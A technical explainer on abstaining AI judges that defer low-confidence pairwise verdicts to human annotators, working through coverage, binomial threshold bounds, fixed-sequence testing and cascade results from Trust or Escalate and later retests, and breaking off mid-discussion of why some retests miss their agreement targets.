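# How much human labelling an abstaining AI judge saves at a fixed level of agreement

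## What an abstaining judge is and how coverage is measured

An AI judge is a large language model that grades another model's output or picks the better of two outputs. Developers use judges to rank chatbots on leaderboards, to score new models on benchmarks, and to supply the preference signal in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score well. Paid human annotators did this work first, and researchers still measure judges against the annotators' labels. An abstaining judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is high enough and leaves the remaining items to people.

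Suppose someone asks two chatbots why bread dough has to rest before it goes into the oven. Answer A explains in three sentences that yeast needs time to produce gas. Answer B runs to a page and includes a recipe the person didn't ask for. A paid annotator reads the question and both answers and marks one as better. An AI judge receives the same text, with an instruction to name the better answer, and returns a single letter, which is its verdict.

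AI judges are useful because they can work at scale. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a developer with a million such pairs to evaluate, far more than people could practically annotate. But a judge returns a letter for every pair, including those on which most people would disagree with it. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes what can happen when nobody screens those verdicts. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first can flip the order of two closely matched models on a leaderboard, and a judge that favours length can train a chatbot to ramble. Keeping the judge's verdict on every item is called unfiltered judging.

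### Confidence, threshold and abstention

A judge needs a confidence score to decide when to abstain. This is a number attached to each verdict that should rise with the chance that humans would agree. The simplest score is the probability the model assigned to the letter it returned, which in the bread example might be 0.90 for answer A. But if the two answers swap places, the same model may assign only 0.50 to the same answer, which means that much of the 0.90 came from the order of presentation. Badshah and colleagues therefore query the judge in both orders and average the two probabilities, which gives 0.70 here. The closer the average is to 0.50, the lower the confidence. Other methods ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Jung and colleagues instead prompt it to imitate several annotators and measure how much the imitations agree.

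The user then picks a threshold, λ. If the confidence score is at least λ, the user keeps the verdict without human review, and it counts as an accepted verdict. If the score is lower, the judge abstains and the pair goes to a person as an escalated item. Some systems use a cascade, a sequence of judges in which a stronger judge sees only the pairs on which a cheaper one abstained. A person then sees only the pairs on which every judge abstained.

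Two ratios describe the result:

coverage = accepted verdicts ÷ all items

human agreement = accepted verdicts that match the human label ÷ accepted verdicts

The denominators differ, and a good deal of confusion comes from overlooking that. The user also states a target agreement, 1 − α, where α is the rate of disagreement the user will tolerate. Someone who can live with one disagreement in ten sets α = 0.1 and a target of 90%. As a probability, the requirement reads:

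P(verdict = human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

### Ten items worked through

The table lists ten invented pairs from highest to lowest confidence. In each row, the last two columns give coverage and human agreement when the threshold equals that row's confidence score, so that the judge decides that pair and every pair above it.

| Item | Confidence | Verdict | Human label | Coverage | Human agreement |
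|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | A | A | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.94 | B | B | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.91 | A | A | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.88 | B | B | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.83 | A | B | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.79 | B | B | 60% | 83% |
| 7 | 0.74 | A | A | 70% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.66 | B | A | 80% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.61 | A | A | 90% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.55 | B | A | 100% | 70% |

Without a threshold, the judge matches the human label on seven of the ten items. For a target of 80% agreement, the user can set the threshold at 0.74. The judge then decides seven items, matches the human label on six of them, and leaves the other three to a person. For a target of 90%, the threshold has to rise to 0.88, and coverage drops from 70% to 40%. The whole drop is due to one confident mistake, on item 5. If the human label for that item had been A, the judge could have met the 90% target at 70% coverage.

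Agreement in the table does not fall steadily. It dips at item 5, recovers, and dips again, so the procedure for choosing λ matters too. At a target of 85%, a procedure that lowers the threshold step by step and stops at the first failure, which is roughly what Jung and colleagues do, keeps four verdicts. One that looks for the lowest threshold meeting the target, as Badshah and colleagues do, keeps seven. (Both add a margin for sampling error, which the table ignores.)

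The agreement target applies only to accepted verdicts. At a threshold of 0.74, the judge accepts items 1 to 7 and matches the human label on six of these seven, or 86%. It would have matched on one of the three items below the threshold. If a person labels those three, nine of the ten labels in the finished set match the human label. The finished set therefore has a lower disagreement rate than the accepted verdicts, equal to their rate multiplied by coverage: 1/7 × 0.7 = 0.1.

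Even a weak judge can meet an agreement target. The guarantee in *SCOPE* holds for any judge, because a weaker one abstains more often, and the procedure abstains on everything when no threshold qualifies. A judge with zero coverage still meets the guarantee but saves no labels. Comparing how much labelling two judges save therefore means comparing their coverage at the same level of agreement.

### What counts as the human label

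When several people have labelled an item, the human label is the one most of them chose. If only one person has labelled it, that person's choice has to stand for human opinion. Jung and colleagues use one dataset of summaries with several annotations per item and two datasets of chatbot answers with one annotation per item.

An agreement target means different things depending on whether the judge is compared with the majority label or with a single annotator. Suppose four out of five annotators prefer answer A in a pair. A verdict of A matches the majority label, but it matches an annotator drawn at random from the five only 80% of the time. On a pool made up entirely of such pairs, a judge that always picks the majority's answer would score 100% against the majority label and about 80% against single annotators, and no threshold would raise the second score to 90%. A coverage figure at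 "90% agreement" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many annotators each label is based on.

Ties raise a similar problem. Badshah and colleagues remove pairs that human annotators called a tie, as Jung and colleagues did earlier, and then draw 2,000 pairs from the rest. Their coverage is therefore a share of only the pairs on which people had a preference. This is a reasonable way to test a method whose only verdicts are A and B, but a user with new pairs can't remove the ties without first having a person look at them.

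### Origins in selective classification

The idea of abstaining is much older than language models. In a 1957 paper (reprinted in Ashok Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977), C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, analysed machines that read printed characters, such as magnetic-ink numerals on cheques. Chow's machine either identifies a character or, if the signal is ambiguous, rejects it. He assigned each outcome a loss, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading, and derived the design with the smallest expected loss. As an alternative, he considered minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. He returned to this tradeoff in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), with a rule that later work describes as rejecting whenever the probability that the best guess is wrong exceeds a threshold.

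Researchers now call this selective classification. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to image recognition. They left out Chow's costs, arguing that nobody can state them sensibly in many applications, such as a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver. Instead, the user sets a tolerable error rate, and the method looks for the highest coverage that stays within it. Plotting error against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows every combination of the two that a given classifier and confidence score can achieve. The last two columns of the table above give such a curve, with agreement in place of error.

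A user can also read the curve in the other direction. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes a bounded-improvement model, which fixes the error rate and maximises coverage, from a bounded-abstention model, which fixes coverage and minimises error. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) takes the bounded-abstention approach, training a network for a coverage the user specifies in advance. Finding how much human labelling a judge saves at a fixed level of agreement is a bounded-improvement problem.

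In the 2017 results, the network could greatly reduce its error rate and still classify most images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, it erred on about 6.5% of images when it had to classify them all. With the permitted error set at 5%, it covered 96% of the test images. At 2% it covered 85%, and at 1% it covered 79%. Chatbot answers are harder, because people disagree more about which of two answers is better than about whether a photograph shows a truck.

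Somebody has to label data before anyone can choose a threshold in this way. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images for the purpose and tested the result on another 5,000. For a judge, the human-labelled items that serve to choose the threshold are the calibration set. It cannot be tiny, because a short run of successes proves little. In the ten-item example the judge matched the human label on all four of its most confident verdicts, which looks like 100% agreement. Now let δ, the error level, be the tolerated probability that the chosen threshold misses the target agreement. For one threshold fixed in advance, after n accepted verdicts without a single disagreement, the exact binomial bound on the true rate of disagreement is

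1 − δ^(1/n)

With δ = 0.1 and n = 4, the bound is 44%, so four matches out of four cannot rule out a judge that disagrees with people on more than 40% of verdicts. Certifying a 90% agreement target requires a bound below 10%. That takes 22 accepted verdicts if they all match people's verdicts, and more if any do not.

Badshah and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, which requires less evidence. It holds on average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, whereas the binomial bound limits the chance of missing the target with the particular set they drew. Under Badshah and colleagues' condition, ten accepted verdicts with no disagreements are enough for a 90% target. This difference in guarantees is one reason two methods can report different coverage for the same judge at the same nominal target.

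Researchers test such guarantees by randomly splitting a labelled dataset into calibration and test items, choosing the threshold on the calibration items, checking it on the test items, and repeating with new splits. The guarantee success rate is the share of splits in which the accepted verdicts met the target on the test items. With δ = 0.1, it should be at least 90%.

### From coverage to labels saved

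Coverage is a share of items, and it can differ from the share of human labels or hours that a user saves. In a project with 1,000 pairs, for example, people might label 500 for calibration. If the judge then reaches 60% coverage on the other 500, it escalates 200 of them to people. The project uses 700 human labels instead of 1,000, a saving of 30%, which is half the coverage. With a million pairs and the same calibration set and coverage, the saving would be almost exactly 60%.

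The share of working time saved can differ from coverage, because the judge does not escalate items at random. If it declines pairs that people also find hard, the escalated items may take longer than average to label. If each takes twice as long as a pair the judge would have decided, 60% coverage saves 43% of working time, ignoring calibration. Geifman and El-Yaniv had good reason to set costs aside for an autopilot, but a human label has a price, so Chow's older question of what a rejection costs can be answered here. The full cost of human work includes the labels used to set the threshold as well as the escalated items.

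Researchers disagree about how much labelling this arrangement saves. Optimists argue that a judge with a good confidence score can do most of the labelling while keeping to an agreement level the user chose in advance. Their main evidence comes from Jung and colleagues. Sceptics accept the coverage figures but argue that they overstate the saving, because they leave out calibration labels and assume that escalated items take only average effort to label. Others recommend a different approach when the user only wants an overall figure, such as how often one chatbot beats another. They would have the judge score every item and people label a random sample, then use the sample to correct the judge's average, instead of dividing the items between judge and people.

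## The case that a judge can take over most of the labelling

Suppose a developer has a million pairs of chatbot answers and wants the accepted verdicts to match people's choices at least 80% of the time. *Trust or Escalate*, a paper Jung and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, reports that a cascade of judges can decide about 79% of such pairs. People would then label roughly 210,000 pairs instead of a million, plus 500 more for calibration. The calibration labels show how low the judges' confidence can fall before their verdicts disagree with people too often, so the developer doesn't have to trust the judges in general.

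A judge can take over most of the labelling only if its accepted verdicts reach the agreement the user asked for and coverage stays high at that level of agreement.

### Choosing a threshold from 500 labels

The procedure starts with 500 items that people have labelled. The judge gives each item a verdict and a confidence score. For any candidate threshold λ, the user counts the items that score at least λ (n) and how many of their verdicts differ from the human label (k). The observed disagreement rate is k/n.

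An observed rate can be low by luck, so Jung and colleagues replace it with an upper bound:

R⁺(λ) = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n verdicts when each has probability R of disagreeing. The bound is the highest true disagreement rate that would still produce k or fewer disagreements with probability at least δ. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation. When k is zero, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), the formula given earlier.

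With a 90% target and δ = 0.1, suppose the judge has 100 accepted verdicts in the calibration set. If five disagree with the human label, the bound is about 9.1% and the threshold passes. If six disagree, the bound is about 10.3% and it fails. With 200 accepted verdicts, the threshold passes with up to 14 disagreements. So the judge's agreement on the calibration set has to exceed the target, reaching 95% with 100 accepted verdicts and 93% with 200. A larger calibration set narrows this margin and lets the user keep more verdicts.

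Testing many thresholds increases the risk of choosing one that misses the target. Each test has a chance of up to δ of passing such a threshold, so if a user tests a hundred thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, the overall chance of error can exceed δ. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Geifman and El-Yaniv's method uses. It divides δ by the number of thresholds, but this makes each test stricter and so lowers coverage.

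Jung and colleagues instead use fixed-sequence testing, a technique from clinical trial statistics. Before looking at the data, the user fixes the order of the tests, from the strictest threshold (say, 0.999) to the loosest. A threshold passes if its bound is no higher than α. The procedure stops at the first failure, and the user keeps the last threshold that passed.

This needs no correction. To end at a threshold where the true rate of disagreement exceeds α, the procedure must pass the first such threshold in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most δ, however many others follow.

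However, the search can end too early, as it did in the ten-item example. Jung and colleagues therefore rely on disagreement tending to rise as the threshold falls. The search also has to start at a threshold low enough for at least 22 calibration items to clear, the minimum for a 90% target.

### The confidence score and coverage

The guarantee holds with almost any confidence score, but the score largely determines coverage. On one of the datasets below, GPT-4 matches people on about 78.5% of items when it decides all of them. If the confidence score for a judge with that match rate ranked every matching verdict above every mismatch, the user could accept all the matches and then add mismatches until they made up 15% of the accepted verdicts. Coverage at an 85% target would then be 0.785 ÷ 0.85, or about 92%. If the score were unrelated to agreement, accepted verdicts would match people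 about 78.5% of the time at every threshold, and coverage at the same target would be close to zero.

Real scores fall in between. AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks verdicts, is the probability that a randomly chosen matching verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatch. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1 and a useless one 0.5. Jung and colleagues measured it for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers. The probability the model assigned to its own verdict had an AUROC of 0.64. The confidence it stated as a number when asked had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance.

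Their alternative, simulated annotators, reached 0.72. The prompt gives the model five earlier choices by one human annotator, and the model predicts that annotator's choice on a new pair. The user repeats this for five annotators and averages the probabilities. The judge picks the answer with the higher average and uses that average as its confidence score. If the predictions are split, the score is near 0.5 and the judge abstains. For datasets with only one human label per item, each prompt contains a different set of labelled examples instead of a different person's choices.

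It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from imitating people. Jung and colleagues also gave the model the same examples with randomly assigned labels. On AlpacaEval, this alone raised AUROC to 0.705, nearly four fifths of the gain. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, random labels made almost no difference (0.734 against 0.731), and real ones raised it only to 0.755. More elaborate scores did no better. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the team had the judge write out its reasoning 20 times per item and measured how much the versions varied in meaning. This ranked verdicts slightly worse than simulated annotators did.

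Jung and colleagues also stress that their method halved calibration error, the average gap between the confidence score and actual agreement. This may do little for coverage, because a score that is always too high can still rank verdicts well, and a user who picks the threshold from labelled data will pick a higher one. Calibration error misleads people who assume that a confidence of 0.9 means 90% agreement.

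### What the cascade adds

The main experiments use Mistral-7B as the first judge, GPT-3.5-turbo as the second, and GPT-4-turbo, the strongest and most expensive, as the third. The user sets each later judge's threshold using the calibration items on which the earlier judges abstained.

The combined disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays below α if each judge's rate does. Each threshold could fail, however, so Jung and colleagues allow each judge an error level of only δ/3. This makes each test harder to pass. With 100 accepted verdicts at a 90% target, a judge is now allowed four disagreements instead of five, and a judge with no disagreements needs 33 accepted verdicts instead of 22. Later judges also have fewer calibration items.

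Cheap judges mainly save fees, but the strength of the judges also affects coverage. In one test on chatbot answers with an 80% agreement target, the cascade with GPT-4 covered 77.6% of items. A weaker cascade, with Mixtral-8×7B (a larger open model from the makers of Mistral-7B) and no GPT-4, covered 68.3%. Both met the target in just over 90% of splits. The weaker cascade leaves people to label 31.7% of items instead of 22.4%, or about two fifths more.

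### Results on three datasets

Jung and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. TL;DR pairs two summaries of the same online post. Chatbot Arena, from which they took about 5,200 pairs, has users compare answers to their own questions. Auto-J is a smaller benchmark for testing judges. The researchers split each dataset at random into calibration and test items 1,000 times, with δ = 0.1. The calibration set had 500 items, except on Auto-J, where it had 392.

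They compared the cascade with simpler ways of using a judge. A heuristic threshold takes the judge's confidence at face value and sets λ = 1 − α, so a 90% target means accepting every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9. Point-estimate calibration uses the labelled items to pick the loosest threshold at which observed disagreement is no higher than α, with no margin for sampling error. Each cell in the table gives coverage, followed by the guarantee success rate.

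| Method | TL;DR, 90% target | Chatbot Arena, 85% target | Auto-J, 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, unfiltered | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4, heuristic threshold | 89.6% / 42.0% | 95.2% / 0.1% | 72.0% / 2.4% |
| Cascade, heuristic thresholds | 64.6% / 0.0% | 79.7% / 0.3% | 84.4% / 0.8% |
| GPT-4, point-estimate calibration | 57.7% / 47.5% | 60.9% / 54.4% | 42.9% / 56.5% |
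| Cascade, full method | 55.7% / 90.8% | 63.2% / 91.0% | 42.6% / 90.2% |

Only the full method met the target in at least 90% of splits, as δ = 0.1 requires. Heuristic thresholds gave higher coverage on every dataset, largely by keeping verdicts that the user's target would have excluded. They almost always missed the target because the judges were overconfident.

One figure for the heuristic threshold looks wrong. GPT-4 with that threshold supposedly covered 89.6% of TL;DR and reached 90% agreement in 42% of splits. But the highest agreement Jung and colleagues report for unfiltered GPT-4 on TL;DR is 78.8%. At that rate, agreement on the accepted verdicts could not have exceeded 88%, even if every declined verdict had been a mismatch. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or they come from different samples.

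Point-estimate calibration is the more serious alternative. With GPT-4, it covered slightly more than the full method on TL;DR and Auto-J, and slightly less on Chatbot Arena. It met the target about half the time, as expected, because when the observed rate of disagreement is right at the limit, the true rate is about as likely to be above it as below.

The comparison sets a cascade against a single judge, and probably one confidence score against another, so it doesn't quite show that the guarantee lowers coverage by two points at most. On Chatbot Arena, Mistral-7B decided about 15% of all pairs as the first judge in the cascade, but none on its own with point-estimate calibration. Given the same scores, point-estimate calibration must accept at least as many verdicts as the stricter exact bound, so the simpler methods seem to have used a weaker score. It remains unclear how much the exact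 bound alone reduces coverage.

The success rate also doesn't show how far the failed splits fell below the target. For the full method, the shortfalls were small. At the 90% target on TL;DR, agreement averaged 90.9%, and the worst of the 1,000 splits reached 88.6%. At the 85% target on Chatbot Arena, the average was 86.2% and the worst split 84.3%. On Auto-J, the worst split fell 0.7 points short of 80%. A user who draws an unlucky calibration set therefore ends up a point or so below the target, at least on data like these.

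On the Auto-J dataset, unfiltered GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 63.2% of items. Jung and colleagues suggest that this may be because Auto-J, unlike the other datasets, lets annotators call a tie. With a target of 80% agreement, the cascade raised agreement on accepted verdicts to 82.1% on average, but it had to leave 57% of the items to people, so a judge cannot take over most of the labelling on this dataset at that target.

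The guarantee assumes that calibration items and new items come from the same source, but in practice a developer usually has labels for answers from old chatbots and wants to evaluate new ones. Jung and colleagues tested this by dividing Chatbot Arena so that no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and the test items. At the 85% target, the method still succeeded in 91.0% of splits, but coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. They call the loss small, though in a million pairs it would leave 78,000 more for people to label. The agreement still held, which makes it more plausible that a developer can label 500 items once and reuse them as new models arrive. However, the chatbots in the test were all from the same period, so the result is only weak evidence that the labels would work for a new generation.

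### The 79% headline

Jung and colleagues' best-known result, stated in their abstract, is that their method guarantees 80% human agreement with almost 80% coverage on a subset of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 "almost never achieves 80% human agreement". The exact coverage was 79.1%, and Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 together gave 88% of the accepted verdicts.

Without abstaining, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on about 78% of these pairs, only two points below the target. Agreement on the accepted verdicts exceeded the target, averaging 81.7%. The user loses a fifth of the verdicts and gains about four points of agreement on the rest.

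The return looks better once the pairs that people label are included. If people label the remaining fifth and their labels count as correct, about 14.5% of the finished set disagrees with the human label (0.791 × 0.183), compared with about 22% if GPT-4 decides everything. Labelling a fifth of the pairs by hand therefore removes about a third of the disagreements, and most of the verdicts come from cheaper models.

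The distance between the target and the judge's unfiltered agreement also helps explain why coverage varies so much between the experiments. In the headline result, the easiest of the four cases, GPT-4 starts about 2 points below the target and coverage is 79%. On Chatbot Arena with a target of 85%, it starts 6.5 points below and coverage is 63%. The gap is 11 points on TL;DR, with 56% coverage, and 17 points on Auto-J, with 43%. Four results from three datasets don't establish a rule, but a user who knows how often a judge agrees with people unfiltered can roughly guess the coverage.

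### Fees and human labels

Jung and colleagues also report large savings in API fees, the charges for calling OpenAI's models, compared with having GPT-4 decide every item. These figures don't measure savings in human work.

The paper reports that, at the 80% target on Chatbot Arena, the cascade with GPT-4 cost 78.5% less than GPT-4 alone, and the weaker cascade cost 87.4% less. Both cascades used a single simulated annotator to keep fees down. These figures exclude the cost of running the open models.

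At the 85% target, the number of simulated annotators makes a large difference:

| Simulated annotators | Coverage | API cost (one GPT-4 pass = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.9% | 0.655 |
| 2 | 61.5% | 1.288 |
| 3 | 62.1% | 1.920 |
| 5 | 63.2% | 2.849 |

The reported saving of up to 40% comes from comparing the cost in each row with the cost of prompting GPT-4 the same number of times. In the last row, the cost is 2.849, compared with 5 for GPT-4. But a developer who now asks GPT-4 once per pair would pay nearly three times as much to get the 63.2% coverage in the main results.

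Going from one simulated annotator to five adds 2.3 points of coverage, which saves 23,000 human labels per million pairs, and costs as much as about 2.2 million single GPT-4 verdicts. The extra fees are worth paying if one human label costs more than about 95 GPT-4 verdicts.

Lower fees can come with more human labelling. The weaker cascade has the lowest fees but escalates the most items. Every version of the method also adds human work compared with unfiltered GPT-4, which needs no human labels. The method saves labels only compared with a project in which people would otherwise have labelled everything. Jung and colleagues did not measure that saving. Their datasets were already labelled, so nobody had to label the escalated items, and the paper doesn't report how much time or money this would have taken. The optimists infer the saving in human labelling from coverage. That inference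 is reasonable when the pool is large and declined items take about as long to label as the rest.

### Newer judges

The judges in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Developers now have much stronger models, so an optimist would expect coverage to have risen. A judge that matched people on 85% of Chatbot Arena pairs without abstaining could decide nearly all of them at an 85% agreement target.

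A brief search found no coverage figures at a stated level of human agreement for any judge released in 2026. The most recent retest of the method, *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), uses cascades of open models, one of which ends in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the same binomial bound to judges that decide whether a factual answer is correct. A judge that isn't confident enough searches the web and tries again before it abstains. With Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, and an error limit of 20%, the judge accepted about 45% of its verdicts on trivia questions without searching. But the correct labels come from comparing each answer with a reference answer, so the figure measures agreement with an answer key rather than with human preferences. People disagree about which of two chatbot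 answers is better more often than they disagree about a trivia answer.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) used a more recent judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Dooskin works at Squoosh, which sells this kind of evaluation. The judge looked at screenshots of two versions of a web page and predicted which had won a real test with customers. It voted 16 to 20 times per pair and abstained unless one version led by a wide enough margin. It decided 49% of 330 tests. Here, too, the standard is what customers did rather than human judgement, and the user sets no target agreement.

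The study gives a reason for caution about using agreement between repeated runs as a confidence score. On tests that Dooskin had held back, the judge was unanimous 33 times. An earlier run had also been unanimous on 31 of those tests, and it gave the same verdict on all 31. Yet the 33 verdicts did slightly worse than chance at predicting the winner, after correcting for how often the new version of a page wins. The sample is too small to settle much, but it shows that a model can consistently repeat the same mistake. Simulated annotators are also repeated runs of one model, so they could fail in the same way. Jung and colleagues' method guards against this with its calibration labels. If confident verdicts often disagreed with people, the bound would exceed α at the strictest thresholds, and the judge would abstain on everything.

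A stronger model is not always a better judge. On 159 of the web page tests, Dooskin found that the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Flash, at nearly three times the cost. Predicting customers' behaviour may be harder than predicting an annotator's preference, so this result is weak evidence about judging chatbot answers. For those answers, any judge's agreement with the Chatbot Arena labels is limited because each label records only one person's choice.

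## The case that reported coverage overstates the saving

Jung and colleagues' cascade decided 63% of Chatbot Arena pairs at an 85% agreement target. This counts as a saving because the accepted verdicts met the target in 91% of splits. If they had met it in only half, a user would have had an even chance of getting labels that fell short of the target. The user could have found out only by paying people to check the accepted verdicts, which is the work the judge was supposed to save. Sceptics therefore count coverage as a saving only where the judge meets the target.

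This case draws on several papers. The measurements come from *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (ICML 2026), in which Gaojie Jin and colleagues retested Jung and colleagues' method with newer open models. They found that it often missed the target agreement level, and they blamed the confidence score. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) makes the same criticism for judges that choose among many answers. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* is relevant to a different concern, that a good average can hide bad results on some kinds of item. Jung and colleagues themselves raise the problem that later items may differ from the calibration set.

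### The retest

Jin and colleagues kept most of the original set-up, with 500 calibration items, δ = 0.1, 1,000 random splits and an 85% target. They used Chatbot Arena, TL;DR, AlpacaEval and HH-RLHF, a dataset of answer pairs that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They built two cascades, both ending in GPT-OSS-120B. The Qwen cascade starts with Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, and the Mistral cascade starts with Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B.

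They also trained a confidence score of their own. For each pair, the judge answers many times, each time with a different handful of example labels in the prompt. A small neural network turns the resulting probabilities into one score. Training shows the network two items at a time, one where the judge matched the human label and one where it didn't, and penalises it unless the match scores higher by at least a margin γ. Jin and colleagues prove a bound on how often the network misorders such pairs on new data:

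expected misordering ≤ misordering on the training pairs at margin γ + a complexity term that shrinks as γ grows

A wide margin γ shrinks the second term but is harder to achieve on the training pairs, so the procedure adjusts γ during training. The bound applies to the order of the scores and does not limit how often accepted verdicts disagree with people. That rate still depends on the threshold test.

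Each cell in the table gives coverage, followed by the guarantee success rate.

| Dataset | Qwen cascade, simulated annotators | Qwen cascade, learned score | Mistral cascade, simulated annotators | Mistral cascade, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% / 90.8% | 38.4% / 94.8% | 52.6% / 72.8% | 54.5% / 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% / 46.9% | 36.9% / 51.6% | 42.5% / 37.0% | 47.2% / 42.8% |
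| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% / 90.2% | 56.4% / 92.7% | 84.8% / 74.0% | 85.2% / 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% / 73.6% | 47.6% / 79.2% | 58.9% / 59.0% | 58.9% / 64.3% |

With simulated annotators, only the Qwen cascade on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena reached the 90% success rate that δ = 0.1 implies. The Mistral cascade had higher coverage but a lower success rate on every dataset. Its 84.8% coverage on Chatbot Arena would look like the best result in this literature if we compared coverage alone.

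The learned score raised the success rate in all eight comparisons, by between 2.5 and 9.3 points, and never reduced coverage. But six of the eight cascade results are still below 90%, and the other two were already above it without the learned score.

The learned score also needs about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset, and these need human labels because training requires knowing whether people agreed with the judge on each one. On TL;DR, the learned score added 1.8 points to the Qwen cascade's coverage, so a project that had to collect those labels would need roughly 167,000 pairs before the added coverage saved as many labels as the training used. On HH-RLHF, where the gain was 5.9 points, it would need about 51,000. Five simulated annotators with five examples each also give 155 different sets of examples, so if the judge runs all of them, as the definition of the score requires,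 it answers 155 times per pair instead of five.

How much the missed targets matter depends on how far the verdicts fell short, which Jin and colleagues don't report. When Jung and colleagues set an 85% target on TL;DR, agreement across their 1,000 splits ranged from 84.2% to 88.8%, so even the worst split missed by less than a point. Raising the target from 85% to 90% reduced coverage on that dataset by about 12 points, or two to three points of coverage per point of agreement. If the shortfalls in the retest were equally small, a slightly stricter threshold would fix them, and the reported coverage would be only a little too high. If the shortfalls were large, much of the coverage reported on HH-RLHF would not count as a saving at the target level of agreement.

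### Does disagreement have to fall steadily?

Jin and colleagues attribute the misses to the original method's assumption of monotonicity, which is that disagreement with people falls steadily as confidence rises. They plotted agreement against confidence for GPT-4, using Jung and colleagues' data and 500 more items from AlpacaEval. Higher confidence did not always bring higher agreement, whether confidence came from the model's own probability or from simulated annotators. Llama3-8B showed the same irregularity on Chatbot Arena.

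The irregularity may well be real, but it can't by itself make the method miss its target. The chance that fixed-sequence testing passes the earliest bad threshold is still at most δ, whether the thresholds after it are good, bad or a mixture. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proves this for error rates in general: "Any ordering leads to valid error control". A poor order reduces statistical power, which here means coverage.

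Suppose a judge is most confident about long, polished answers that people don't especially like. Its 100 most confident verdicts on the calibration set include 18 disagreements, and the next 200 include only 6. At an 85% agreement target, the strictest threshold fails and the search stops, so the judge abstains on everything, which avoids bad labels but saves no labelling. A threshold that accepted all 300 verdicts would have passed easily, because only 24 of them, or 8%, are disagreements.

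*Learn then Test* also contains a remedy that requires no extra labels. The search can start at several points along the sequence, with δ divided among them. In the example, a second start at the looser threshold would recover all 300 verdicts. Dividing δ makes the test stricter at every step, however. With 100 accepted verdicts and an 85% target, a threshold passes with up to 10 disagreements if there is one start, but only 7 if there are five.

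The belief that fixed-sequence testing requires monotonic risk is understandable. Jung and colleagues justify using the method by noting that the risk is "near-monotonic", and their proof extends one from a 2021 paper by Bates and colleagues, whose method did require monotonicity. The printed proof shows that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ at any single threshold, then applies the bound to the threshold selected using the data. That last step needs justification, because the selected threshold might have passed by chance. Monotonicity would justify it, but so does the argument about the earliest bad threshold, which doesn't assume monotonicity. Jin and colleagues reprint the proof without adding this justification. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a widely used tutorial, may have added to the confusion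 by introducing fixed-sequence testing as an improvement for the monotone case.

Jin and colleagues' results also count against their explanation. Their example of irregular confidence is Llama3-8B with simulated annotators on Chatbot Arena. But the Qwen cascade, which uses Llama3-8B as its first judge, met the target in 90.2% of splits in that same setting.

Better ranking doesn't mean a higher success rate across datasets either. Simulated annotators separated matches from mismatches slightly better on HH-RLHF than on AlpacaEval (an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.59 for Llama3-8B, and 0.65 against 0.61 for Qwen2.5-72B), but the cascade succeeded in 46.9% of splits on HH-RLHF and 90.8% on AlpacaEval. A simpler version of the learned score, trained without the adaptive margin, ranked HH-RLHF verdicts better than simulated annotators did for both models, yet the success rate dropped to 37.9%. Jin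 and colleagues give no ranking figures for GPT-OSS-120B, so it may have behaved differently.

They support their explanation with a simulation that adds noise to an artificial confidence score. As the noise grows, the score ranks items less well and agreement rises less steadily with confidence. But the simulation never chooses a threshold or checks a target, so it doesn't test whether these problems are linked to missed targets.

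*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* extends the criticism to judges that pick the best of many answers. Such a judge must spread its probability over all the answers, and a higher score no longer reliably means more agreement with people. This is a good reason to expect poor coverage on these tasks, but not to expect a correctly run fixed-sequence test to miss its target.

### What else could explain the misses

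Part of the shortfall could be noise, because the guarantee concerns the true rate of disagreement but researchers check it on a limited number of test items. A threshold with a true agreement of 85.5% will often score below 85% on a few hundred items. But if the true agreement meets the target in at least 90% of splits, and fresh test items are as likely to overstate it as to understate it, the measured success rate shouldn't fall much below 45%. It would be that low only if nearly every threshold's true agreement were exactly at the target. Noise alone therefore probably can't explain the Mistral cascade's 37.0% success rate on HH-RLHF.

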